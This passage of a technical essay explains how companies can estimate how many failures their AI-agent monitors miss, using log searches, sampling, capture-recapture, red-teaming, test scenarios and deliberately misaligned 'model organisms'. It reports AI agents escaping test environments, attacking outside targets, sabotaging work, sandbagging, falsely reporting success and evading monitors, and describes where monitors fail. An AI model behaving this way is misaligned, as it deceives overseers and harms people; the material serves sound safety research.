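After an alert reveals one failure, a company can search its logs for others that left similar traces. Anthropic ran such a search on its own cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spread over six runs.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found a group with internet access that the review had left out. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9% of the total) for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and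 no others as severe.

The first review missed the fourth incident because it did not include that incident's transcripts, so a better scanner would not have helped. Before searching, a company should list every place where it stores agent logs, including logs from test environments and from subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. Finding the four incidents again is a reasonable check on the wider search, but it is weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of event, because Anthropic already knew about these four and was looking for the same kind.

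One clear advantage of a string search over a language model is that the agent's explanations can't stop it from flagging a match. For a coding agent, useful strings might include commands that delete files, settings that disable tests and the addresses of public code repositories. Most matches will be harmless, and the search will miss failures that leave no typical string, such as a false report of success, which looks much like a true one.

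Searching the agent's reasoning for admissions of harm also finds only some failures. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, had several models continue the most serious UK AISI run in a simulation. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the continuations with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The failures this search finds are also likely to be the easiest for a monitor that reads the reasoning to catch.

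A second scanner, another language model, can read the transcripts for failures that have no fixed string to search for. It uses a low threshold for flagging them. Reviewers can tolerate more false alarms from it than from a monitor that interrupts people at work, because it runs once over stored logs. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a process for building such tools in which developers first prepare the logs, then alternate between designing the scanner and validating it.

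Validation should include a check for blind spots that the scanner shares with the monitor. In the earlier regression test, the monitor flagged 178 of 200 old positives and missed 22. A new scanner that catches 180 of the 200 but only 2 of those 22 will add little. A scanner that catches 150 overall and 15 of the 22 is much more useful for finding failures the monitor misses, despite its lower recall. Using a different model for the scanner or showing it different evidence may help. The jump from 1% to 50% in the Mythos 5 replay suggests that at least one scanner should read the actions without the reasoning.

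Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss what the scanner flags. When Anthropic checked its training environments for flaws, it found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms. A second person should therefore reread a sample of the dismissed transcripts without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

### What random reading of unflagged sessions can show

The searches so far can find some of the monitor's misses but can't show how many remain. A random sample of unflagged sessions can put an upper limit on that number, though the limit may be very loose.

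Suppose the agent has produced 1,000,000 transcripts. The monitor flagged 10,000, and reviewers read all of these and confirmed 80 failures. The company then picks 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts at random, and reviewers find no failures in them, so the monitor seems to have caught every failure.

But as with clean replays, after *n* clean readings the 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged transcripts that contain failures is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 readings the bound is 0.1%, so the monitor may have missed as many as 990 failures in the 990,000 unflagged transcripts. Its recall would then be 80 / (80 + 990), or about 7.5%. The sample is compatible with any recall from about 7.5% to 100%.

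More reading narrows the range slowly. To show that recall is at least 50%, the company must rule out more than 80 misses, which takes about 37,000 clean readings. To show that recall is at least 80%, the company must rule out more than 20 misses, which takes about 148,500 clean readings, or more than 12,000 hours at five minutes each. These figures also assume that readers recognise every failure they read.

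The company can make better use of its effort by reading more of the transcripts that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. It then has to reweight the results. If readers read one in ten transcripts from a score band, each failure they found there counts as ten. The table shows invented results for the same 3,000 readings split between two score bands.

| Score band | Unflagged transcripts | Read | Failures found | Each one stands for | Estimated misses |
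|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Lower | 970,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 970 | 0 (upper bound about 2,910) |

An even sample of 3,000 would have included only about 60 transcripts from the upper band and most likely none of its failures. The uneven sample contained four real misses, which the company can add to the labelled set. The company can also use the sample to estimate that lowering the threshold to flag the whole upper band would catch about 40 more failures. Reviewers would then have 30,000 flags to read instead of 10,000.

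The uneven sample has made the estimate of total recall worse. The estimate is 80 / 120, or 67%, but the lower band could now contain up to about 2,910 misses instead of 990, because fewer people looked there. That many misses would put recall under 3%. The estimate is also unstable, because one failure found in the lower band would have counted as 970 and lowered the estimate from 67% to 7%.

Reading transcripts near the threshold helps find failures that the monitor scored slightly too low to flag. It doesn't help with failures that got very low scores, as most of the Mythos 5 actions did. To find those, the company can read more of the transcripts where another signal is high, such as the second scanner's score, the length of the session or the agent's access to important systems. Any such signal will do, provided that every unflagged transcript has a known, nonzero chance of being selected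 and each failure is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

### Estimating the total from the overlap between two channels

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of failures in a set of logs from two channels that both searched them. If one channel finds *n*₁ failures, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same, then

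estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose the monitor finds 60 failures and users report 40, with 30 in both groups. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 30 = 80, and the monitor's recall is 60 / 80, or 75%. The two channels together found 70 different failures, so an estimated ten more went unnoticed.

The monitor flagged 30 of the 40 user-reported failures, which gives the same 75% recall directly. Capture-recapture adds an estimate of the total but no new evidence about recall, and with 40 reports, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The method also assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch a user-reported failure than any other. Suppose another 80 failures are too subtle for the monitor or any user to notice. The true total is then 160 and recall is 37.5%, but the company would still count 60, 40 and 30, so it couldn't detect the error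 from those figures.

The tester study makes it possible to try the method where the true total is known. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that it had shown to people, and the published counts give the full overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

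In real use, nobody would know about the 110 commands that both auto mode and people let through. Capture-recapture would estimate the total from the 937 commands that auto mode caught, the 143 that people caught and the 137 that both caught. This gives 937 × 143 / 137, or about 978 commands, and a recall of 96% for auto mode. Its true recall on these commands was 89%, because it missed 116 of them rather than the estimated 41. The method overestimated recall because auto mode did better on the commands that people noticed than on the ones they didn't, as one would expect if some commands look more dangerous than others. All of the commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, so the error could be much larger with less obvious failures.

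A monitor that blocks actions can instead make estimated recall too low, because users don't report harm that never happened. Suppose users hadn't reported 20 of the 30 shared failures in the earlier example because the monitor had blocked the actions. Users would then have reported 20 failures, 10 of which the monitor had found, and estimated recall would fall from 75% to 50% although the monitor was no worse. With a third channel, statisticians can model some of this dependence, but no statistical model can recover failures that leave no trace in any channel.

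### Why regraded flagged sessions don't give recall

Companies often have many flagged sessions. Regrading them may take little effort, but it isn't necessarily a good way to measure a monitor. Anthropic regraded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

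Calculating auto mode's recall requires the number of serious actions it blocked as well as the number it let through. The comparison reports only how many sessions ended up containing harm, so neither percentage is a miss rate. Suppose 24 of 1,000 flagged auto mode sessions each contain one serious harmful action, which gives a reported share of 2.4%. Auto mode's recall on these sessions would be 90% if it had blocked 216 other such actions, but 50% if it had blocked only 24.

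The comparison also can't measure the safety pipeline's own recall, because it includes only sessions that the pipeline flagged. Any quiet failures that the pipeline misses are absent from both percentages. The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% may also partly reflect who uses each mode and for what work, since Anthropic did not assign the modes at random. The result still suggests that auto mode sessions end in serious harm less often, as Anthropic claims.

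The regraded sessions are still a good place to look for positives. A harmful action in an auto mode session is usually one that auto mode failed to block and a different system found. A company could check such cases by hand and add them to its labelled set as known misses. It shouldn't calculate recall from them, because they are all misses and recall would be close to zero.

### Few incidents at launch

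All of these channels take time to produce examples, but a company wants to know its monitor's recall on the day it switches models. UK AISI's security alert came three days after the unsanctioned activity began. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three incidents and about seven months to find the one from January. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic by then described as an older model. Some examples will turn up only when the company is about to switch models again.

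A company can shorten the wait by giving the new agent to its own staff first. If the staff run 20,000 sessions before the wider release, a serious failure that occurs in one session in 10,000 can be expected to appear twice, with a 14% chance of not appearing. A milder failure that occurs in 1.9% of sessions, the rate Transluce found for severe monitor evasion, would appear about 380 times. Internal use can therefore supply enough positives to measure recall on common failures, and perhaps one or two examples of the rare ones.

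With staff sessions, the company can also keep the full transcript, including any reasoning it can see, and ask the employee whether they wanted the agent to do what it did. It can run the second scanner over every session while there are still few enough to manage. But employees may give the agent different tasks and wider permissions than customers do, and may know better what to watch for, so the mix of failures in their sessions may differ from the mix after release.

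If the monitor blocks actions during this stage, it changes the transcripts. In a limited number of replays, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a similar action, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. A blocked session shows what the agent attempted and how it reacted to the block, but not what it would have done without the monitor. For less dangerous actions, the company can let the monitor record its scores without blocking, so that the transcript shows the whole failure and users have a chance to report it.

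Test runs are another early source of failures. The incidents at Anthropic and UK AISI all happened during tests, so a company that builds or tests its own agent may have failures of the new model in its logs before the first customer uses it. Companies may be neglecting these logs. Anthropic says that, apart from some high-risk tests, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished.

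## Provoking failures through red-teaming and test scenarios

A company can try to make its new coding agent fail in tests instead of waiting for it to fail in real use. "Red-teaming" can mean any of several methods of doing this. Each method produces a different kind of misbehaviour example, so a recall figure measured on "red-team examples" means little unless the reader knows which method the testers used.

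### Three practices with one name

The quickest way to get examples is to instruct the new model to misbehave. A tester might ask the agent to fix a bug and also to disable a failing test without saying so. If the model complies, nearly every run produces an example of misbehaviour, and the tester can choose which types of failure to cover. However, the monitor's recall on these examples may differ from its recall on misbehaviour that the agent wasn't told to carry out.

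Testers can also place the model in a scenario where it may misbehave without being told to. For example, they can give an agent a speed target that no legitimate code could reach and see whether it cheats. Testers can use these failures to measure the monitor's recall on the new model's own misbehaviour, but only in a contrived setting. The mix of failure classes depends on which temptations the testers thought of.

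A third group of testers searches for failures that the monitor misses. They revise each attempt after seeing the monitor's verdict and keep the ones it doesn't flag. Recall on these examples is zero because of how they were chosen, but they can help the team estimate the monitor's worst-case recall. Suppose the search finds a kind of data deletion that the monitor missed. The team produces 50 more examples of it, and the monitor flags 10. Recall on the weakest known class is then 20%, though a longer search might find a weaker one. The team can't treat 20% as the monitor's average recall across failures, because nobody knows how often the agent would delete data this way unprompted.

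This kind of search needs a labelling rule that defines misbehaviour by actions rather than intent. Otherwise the testers will collect many transcripts in which it is unclear whether the monitor missed anything.

### How many runs fifty positives take

Testers who wait for unprompted failures can estimate how many runs they need by dividing the number of failures they want by the failure rate per run. At a failure rate of 1%, 50 failures take about 5,000 runs on average. But 5,000 runs will produce at least 50 failures only about half the time, so testers who want a 95% chance need about 6,200.

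Failure rates on the same scenarios vary greatly between models. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that resemble the UK AISI incident of July 2026. Each challenge gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model then tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. The last column of the table is calculated from these rates.

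| Model | Runs in which it attempted delivery | Runs needed for about 50 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 83 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 156 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 625 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 714 |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 5,000 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 16,700 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% | unknown |

A company that moved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 would need 200 times as many runs to collect the same number of positives. It would also have to check how many different scenarios the positives came from, since 50 failures from three scenarios are much less informative than 50 failures from 40.

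Testers can sometimes elicit more failures by changing the scenario. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account. Scenarios with fewer obstacles would probably produce more failures from these three. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope, so an easier scenario might change little. Testers can also count less advanced misbehaviour. Every model except Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested an attack on an outsider, even if it never delivered one. Runs that stop at this stage belong in a separate failure class because they give the monitor less evidence.

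### Labels from a sandbox

Labelling thousands of runs by hand would take a long time, but testers can avoid most of that work by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of its working environment with no connection to real systems. Before each run, a script records the contents of every file and stores a hidden copy of the original tests. After the run, it checks for changed test files, missing files outside the folder the agent was allowed to touch, and cases where the agent reported success but the hidden tests fail. These checks label each run without relying on the monitor or on anyone's reading of the transcript.

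Impossible tasks make the check even simpler. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, used coding problems that demanded an unreachable running time or an impossibly short solution, so a model that passes the tests must have cheated.

Outcome checks make mistakes, mainly with attempts that fail. In two of the sabotage tests that Guan and colleagues used, the monitor often flagged a model that had tried to do harm and failed. The labels recorded no harm, so these flags counted as false alarms until the researchers filtered out some of the runs. They also checked the monitor's apparent misses, and in all but one group of outcome tests, the only ones they found seemed to come from wrong labels. A company should therefore decide beforehand whether a failed attempt counts as a positive, and reread the misses before it reports recall.

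A sandbox also needs working tools. In the challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues built, a language model generated the output of every command, so the labels could only record what the tested model tried to do.

### MALT

METR (2025) published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. The transcripts include both prompted and unprompted misbehaviour.

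To find unprompted cases, METR searched its existing test runs for abnormal scores and telltale keywords, with some help from automatic classifiers, and reviewed the candidates by hand. It found 103 transcripts of reward hacking, in which the model exploits its task or environment in an unintended way, and 32 in which the model gave up with ample resources left. METR also looked for serious sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but found none.

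METR therefore produced examples of sandbagging by telling Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage or refuse tasks in various ways without getting caught, which led to 1,505 transcripts. The model often mentioned its instructions in its reasoning, so METR had another model rewrite those phrases. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The rewritten transcripts are therefore off-policy. METR put the reasoning from all the other runs through the same editing step, so that signs of editing wouldn't reveal which runs were positives.

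At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. The reward hacking was unprompted and the sandbagging was prompted, so the gap could come from the type of behaviour or from how METR obtained it. A fair comparison would need prompted and unprompted transcripts of the same behaviour, but METR had no natural sandbagging, and its attempts to prompt models into reward hacking did not work very well. The type of behaviour clearly does matter. When METR hid the reasoning, monitors became noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging, some of which leaves no sign in the agent's actions. Detection of reward hacking barely changed, though few of those runs had visible reasoning to hide.

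METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious, so recall on subtler sandbagging could be well below 78%. The reward hacking figure may also be too high, because a failure that produces a strange score or a suspicious keyword is probably easier to notice.

METR reviewed 1,014 harmless transcripts in MALT by hand and presumed that another 8,229 were harmless, with an expected label error of about 6%. If those errors are all overlooked misbehaviour, a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6% on the unreviewed transcripts. METR avoided this problem by testing monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

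### METR's side-task tests

In January 2026, METR published early results from a test that used only instructed behaviour. Each agent received one of six main tasks, such as looking up an election result, and one of nine side tasks to complete without alerting an observer. The side tasks ranged from copying a line of text into a file to installing a software package with a known security hole. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript, but not the side-task instruction, and estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task.

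For each pair of agent and monitor, METR set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which the agent had only a main task. It then counted how many successful side tasks the monitor flagged. With GPT-5 as the agent, monitors caught 52% on average when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 72% and 78%. These figures are from a July 2026 correction. The original post reported a much larger gain from seeing GPT-5's reasoning. The smaller gain for Sonnet 4.5 may be because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. In general, more capable agents got more side tasks past the monitors, and more capable monitors caught more of them.

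The 5% threshold is approximate. With 120 innocent runs, the six highest-scoring ones determine where it falls, and the true false positive rate could be roughly 2% to 10%. METR found that this uncertainty widened some confidence intervals from at most about 10 percentage points to about 50. A company that can tolerate only 1% false positives would need about 600 innocent runs just to have six above the threshold. It also can't reuse METR's recall figures, because the monitor would catch less misbehaviour at 1%.

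### Comparing models on a common suite

After a model change, a company wants to know whether the monitor works better or worse on the new model than on the old one. Guan and colleagues designed a suite of tests for this comparison. They run the same tests on every model, usually with GPT-5 as the monitor. Some tests check outcomes, as the impossible coding tasks do. Others use maths and physics problems with only a few solution routes, and check whether the monitor can find one of them in the model's reasoning. A third type makes one change to the prompt, such as adding a hint, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.

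The researchers score each test as

recall × (1 − false positive rate).

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves more often than another. But monitors with the same score can differ in important ways. A monitor with a recall of 0.80 and no false alarms gets the same score as one with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 20%, and most companies could use only the first.

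When a test uses hints, recall has to be adjusted because the model may pick the hinted answer even without the hint. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must therefore cause at least 60 of every 85 such answers (71%), but we can't tell which ones. The monitor's adjusted recall is 100% if it flags at least 71% of these answers. In this example the hint actually causes 80 of the 85, so a monitor could catch only 60 of those 80 and still score 100%. Such a test can compare two models, but it can't supply individual positives for a labelled set unless the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint.

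Guan and colleagues drop a test for every model in the comparison if any one model misbehaves too rarely in it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same score and keeps only cases where the change to the prompt alters the model's output at least 5% of the time. These rules prevent conclusions based on only a few positives. But they also leave fewer tests for comparisons with a better-behaved model, and may exclude the tests where its behaviour has changed most.

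Recall was relatively high in all but one group of outcome tests. In that group, the model's tools fail or it lacks essential information, and it misbehaves by claiming to have finished. A false claim takes little planning, so the model's reasoning may contain nothing for a monitor to find. A company should therefore measure recall on false reports of success separately.

### When the model recognises the test

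Low failure rates in a test scenario are hard to interpret if the model knows it is being tested. In the challenges of Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 had the highest attack rate, 60%, and raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models had attack rates of 0.3% or 0% and recognised the test far more often. This could mean that they behave better or that they are better at spotting tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell which. If they are better at spotting tests, they may still misbehave in deployment, and the labelled set will have no examples of how they do it.

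Recognising a test can also increase misbehaviour, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack them thinking nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. Its attack rate of 32% could therefore be higher or lower than it would be in real work. Recall measured on its transcripts may also be wrong, because remarks about fabricated results could mislead a monitor. Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack on a real organisation for a similar reason, since the model described its surroundings as simulated.

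Counting such remarks probably understates how many tests a model could recognise. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests. When researchers showed separate copies of GPT-5.2 the complete transcripts and asked whether they were tests, the copies correctly identified at least 98.9% of the tests in every group. They also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about it while working, so the share of tests it recognises while working probably lies between the two measures.

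### Building scenarios from real usage

One remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran tasks drawn from their own staff's sessions. Models asked to pick the test out of a pair of transcripts did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But when the researchers used the same environment for scenarios that offered an opportunity for sabotage, the models could pick out the tests more easily, evidently because the tasks themselves were unusual.

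In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated step and choose the most realistic version. They measured how often the model ranked a test transcript as more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. The rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

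The more realistic tests also produced a different mix of failures. Sonnet 4.6 complied more often with harmful requests hidden in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed and skipped approval steps in long jobs. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. A monitor's overall recall on the cruder tests could therefore differ from its recall in deployment, even if its recall on each type of failure were measured correctly.

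OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real conversations. For coding agents, the researchers had a language model imitate the results of tool calls, and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. A judge that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these resources, the judge chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

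The chatbot results also suggest that the prompts behind a company's old failures are a poor guide to how a new model's failure rates will change. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave were right in 54%, close to chance. Both figures exclude misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. With those included, the simulation was right in 84% of cases. Outside researchers can run the same kind of simulation on public chats, but OpenAI found that the predictions were least accurate for technical and agentic misbehaviour, which matters most for a coding agent.

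Realistic scenarios yield few positives because real failures are rare. For example, OpenAI tracked "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this in about 35 of every 100,000 conversations, so finding 50 positives would take about 142,000 conversations. The simulation had predicted a rate 21 times lower, so a company relying on it would have planned for nearly 3 million conversations. OpenAI suggests that future versions of the simulation could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards.

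### Refusals change the mix

Instructing the model to misbehave avoids these low yields only if it complies. For MALT, METR also tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen models, but those models followed the instructions to sandbag far less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. All of MALT's prompted sandbagging therefore comes from one model, and other models might sandbag differently.

Refusals remove more examples from some failure classes than from others. In METR's side-task tests, OpenAI's o3-pro almost always refused to install the package with the security hole or to run a tool that searches for system weaknesses. GPT-5, as a monitor, caught nearly every agent that did run that tool, so the refusals removed some of the positives that are easiest to catch.

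Suppose a company instructs its old agent to run such a tool in 50 sessions and to slip a line of text into a file in another 50. The monitor's recall is 0.95 on the tool and 0.55 on the text, or 0.75 overall. The new agent refuses to run the tool in 45 of its 50 sessions but always writes the text. Overall recall falls to 0.59, even though the monitor's recall on each task is unchanged. The company should therefore report recall for each failure class, along with the number of refusals. Telling the agent that it is being tested might persuade it to comply, but the transcript would then contain a reassurance that is absent from real failures, and deleting it would make the transcript off-policy.

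Testers should also keep refusals separate from covert misbehaviour. Souly and colleagues gave four models the chance to sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed sabotage, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help. An automatic grader flagged some runs as sabotage, but every flagged run the researchers checked was a false alarm, so people should check flagged runs before adding them to a labelled set.

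## Training deliberately misaligned versions of the new model

If a new model refuses to misbehave on request and rarely does so in test scenarios, its developer can train a copy that does, called a model organism. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A company that rents its coding agent usually can't make a model organism unless the developer offers fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for making one, which is that researchers know what to look for in a model they have trained to fail in a particular way, but often don't know the true labels when misalignment is natural.

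### How researchers make a model organism

The easiest method is to instruct the model, in a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), to act as a saboteur. This needs no training, but the model may refuse, and deleting the instruction afterwards makes the transcript off-policy.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations avoids both problems once the training has worked. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, describe how they made three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotage Anthropic's own work:

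1. They collected real requests from inside Anthropic, including coding sessions, along with unrelated requests.
2. For the Anthropic requests, they told the model in a system prompt to sabotage the company and let it plan in a scratchpad before answering. For the unrelated ones, it answered normally.
3. They deleted the system prompt and the scratchpad.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining text, so that it learned to sabotage Anthropic without an instruction.

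The edited examples are off-policy, but they serve only as training data, and the finished organism's own transcripts are on-policy.

Researchers can also fine-tune a model on documents about the behaviour. One of the three saboteurs received extra training on invented documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it commit serious safety violations.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations of misbehaviour. The builders choose tasks whose tests have a loophole, and they reward any solution that passes. If the model works out how to exploit the loophole, it learns to do so again, and it may start to misbehave in other ways too.

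Some organisms combine several methods. Anthropic did this to reproduce one from an earlier study, a model meant to exploit 51 supposed biases in the system that scores its answers. After an initial round of training, the researchers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), then trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective. They kept 5 of the 51 biases out of the preference data to test whether the model had learned the general goal. Behaviour on such held-out cases is especially useful for a labelled set, because nobody showed the model how to misbehave in them.

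### Which transcripts are positives

A model trained to be misaligned still behaves well much of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three such models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, with 168 prompts on other subjects. Over eight attempts at each prompt, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

A deliberately misaligned model may not misbehave in every session, so labelling all its transcripts as positives would distort a recall estimate. Suppose the model misbehaves in 300 of 1,000 sessions, and the monitor flags 270 of these and 20 of the other 700. The monitor's recall is 0.90 (270/300), but if all 1,000 sessions are labelled as positives, it appears to be 0.29 (290/1,000).

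Subtle sabotage by the organism is the hardest to label. Treutlein and colleagues had a model grade responses for any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it found some even in the work of benign models. When it looked only for clear signs, such as destruction that no mistake could explain, it found them in all three saboteurs and in none of the benign models. If the ordinary model introduces a security hole in 10% of tasks and the organism does so in 30%, perhaps a third of the organism's security holes would have appeared anyway, but there is no way to tell which ones from the comparison. A company could label every such hole as a positive under a rule about outcomes, or keep only the clear cases, though these are easier for the monitor to catch.

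A deliberately misaligned model can also reveal bad intentions and then behave well. In one of the transcripts that Treutlein and colleagues published, an employee pressures a saboteur model to deploy another model without authorisation. In its reasoning, the saboteur mentions a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considers whether the request is a test. It then checks whether the employee has the authority they claim, finds that they don't, and refuses. A rule that labels transcripts only by the model's actions would count this one as harmless, although most people would want a monitor to flag it. The company should give such cases their own label.

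Some organisms misbehave only in particular circumstances, so the choice of tasks matters too. The two saboteurs trained with the subtler prompt committed clear sabotage in less than 1% of responses on coding sessions from outside users, so running them on ordinary customer work would yield few clear positives. Treutlein and colleagues measured these rates by regenerating single turns in existing sessions. For testing a monitor, it would be better to let the organism work through whole tasks, so that it writes every model turn in the transcript.

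### How close an organism stays to the original model

The main argument for organisms is that their transcripts come from a network very similar to the deployed one. If the training adds the chosen failure and changes little else, the organism will write in the new model's style, reason at similar length and use tools in the same way. An organism can also produce a rare kind of failure hundreds of times.

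Developers can test whether the training changed anything else. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, have the organism and the original model answer the same maths questions, then ask a language model judge which of the two wrote each piece of reasoning. If the judge is right only half the time, it can't tell the two models' reasoning apart. They also compare the models' general knowledge and the quality of their ordinary conversation.

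Some published organisms do badly on these tests. Wang, Bau and Wallace examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to apply a hidden rule, for example in deciding whether to buy a car. These organisms averaged 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% for natural reasoning. The training had taught them to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and the example shown in the paper gave no explanation even when asked. Retraining with DPO brought the organisms much closer to the original.

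Developers sometimes mix ordinary conversations into the training data to keep an organism's behaviour otherwise normal, but this can change its style. In a second set of organisms, trained to have biases in medical decisions, adding these conversations made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. With one source of conversations, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model.

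Blending the organism's weights with the original model's worked better:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × organism's weights, where *q* lies between 0 and 1.

One organism, which chose aggressive treatment for younger patients, gave the biased answer about three-quarters of the time both before blending and at *q* = 0.8. At that setting, its medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards the original model's. At *q* = 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to use. These organisms had at most 8 billion parameters and answered short questions, so a coding agent may need a different *q*. The style check should also use coding sessions.

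### Why organisms may be too easy to catch

A deliberately misaligned model may state its intentions more openly than a naturally misaligned one would. The auditor who examined the three saboteurs found statements of intent in their scratchpads, and got more by writing the start of the model's reply. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this might work only on models made using system prompts or synthetic documents.

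How much an organism reveals also depends on its training. *AuditBench* (2026) reports on organisms built from Llama 3.3 70B with various hidden behaviours. Those trained on documents confessed more readily under questioning than those trained on demonstrations, and further training against confession made all of them confess far less. A model that confesses when questioned won't necessarily mention its plans while it writes code. But a monitor that reads the reasoning would probably have higher recall on an organism that does mention them, so the company should calculate recall separately for positives with and without stated intent.

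Training an organism to hide its intentions can cause the opposite error. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, warns that training directly against a monitor that sees the model's reasoning would make the model unrealistically good at keeping secrets. Recall measured on such an organism could therefore be too low. The builders effectively decide how hard the test is, with little evidence about how well a naturally misaligned model would hide its intentions.

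Frequent misbehaviour can also inflate recall when labels apply to whole sessions. Suppose a monitor catches each act of sabotage with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. It will flag half of the sessions with one act, but 97% of those with five. If the deployed model usually misbehaves once per session and the organism five times, testing on the organism will greatly overestimate the monitor's recall on the deployed model. Labelling each action separately avoids this problem.

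### The organisms Anthropic has used

Anthropic built several deliberately misaligned models, mainly to test its pre-deployment audit, in which people and automated agents investigate whether a new model is misaligned. The results are also relevant to monitors because they show which kinds of misbehaviour are easy to find.

Four of the organisms were versions of Claude Sonnet 4, from research on how reward hacking during training can lead to wider misalignment. Anthropic used realistic variants of its normal training process to make them subtly misaligned. The automated audit rated each of the four as less aligned than its baseline model, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in each. The review also found milder problems in all four baselines, which Anthropic attributes to how it trained them. Baseline transcripts therefore also need labels before anyone uses them as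 harmless examples.

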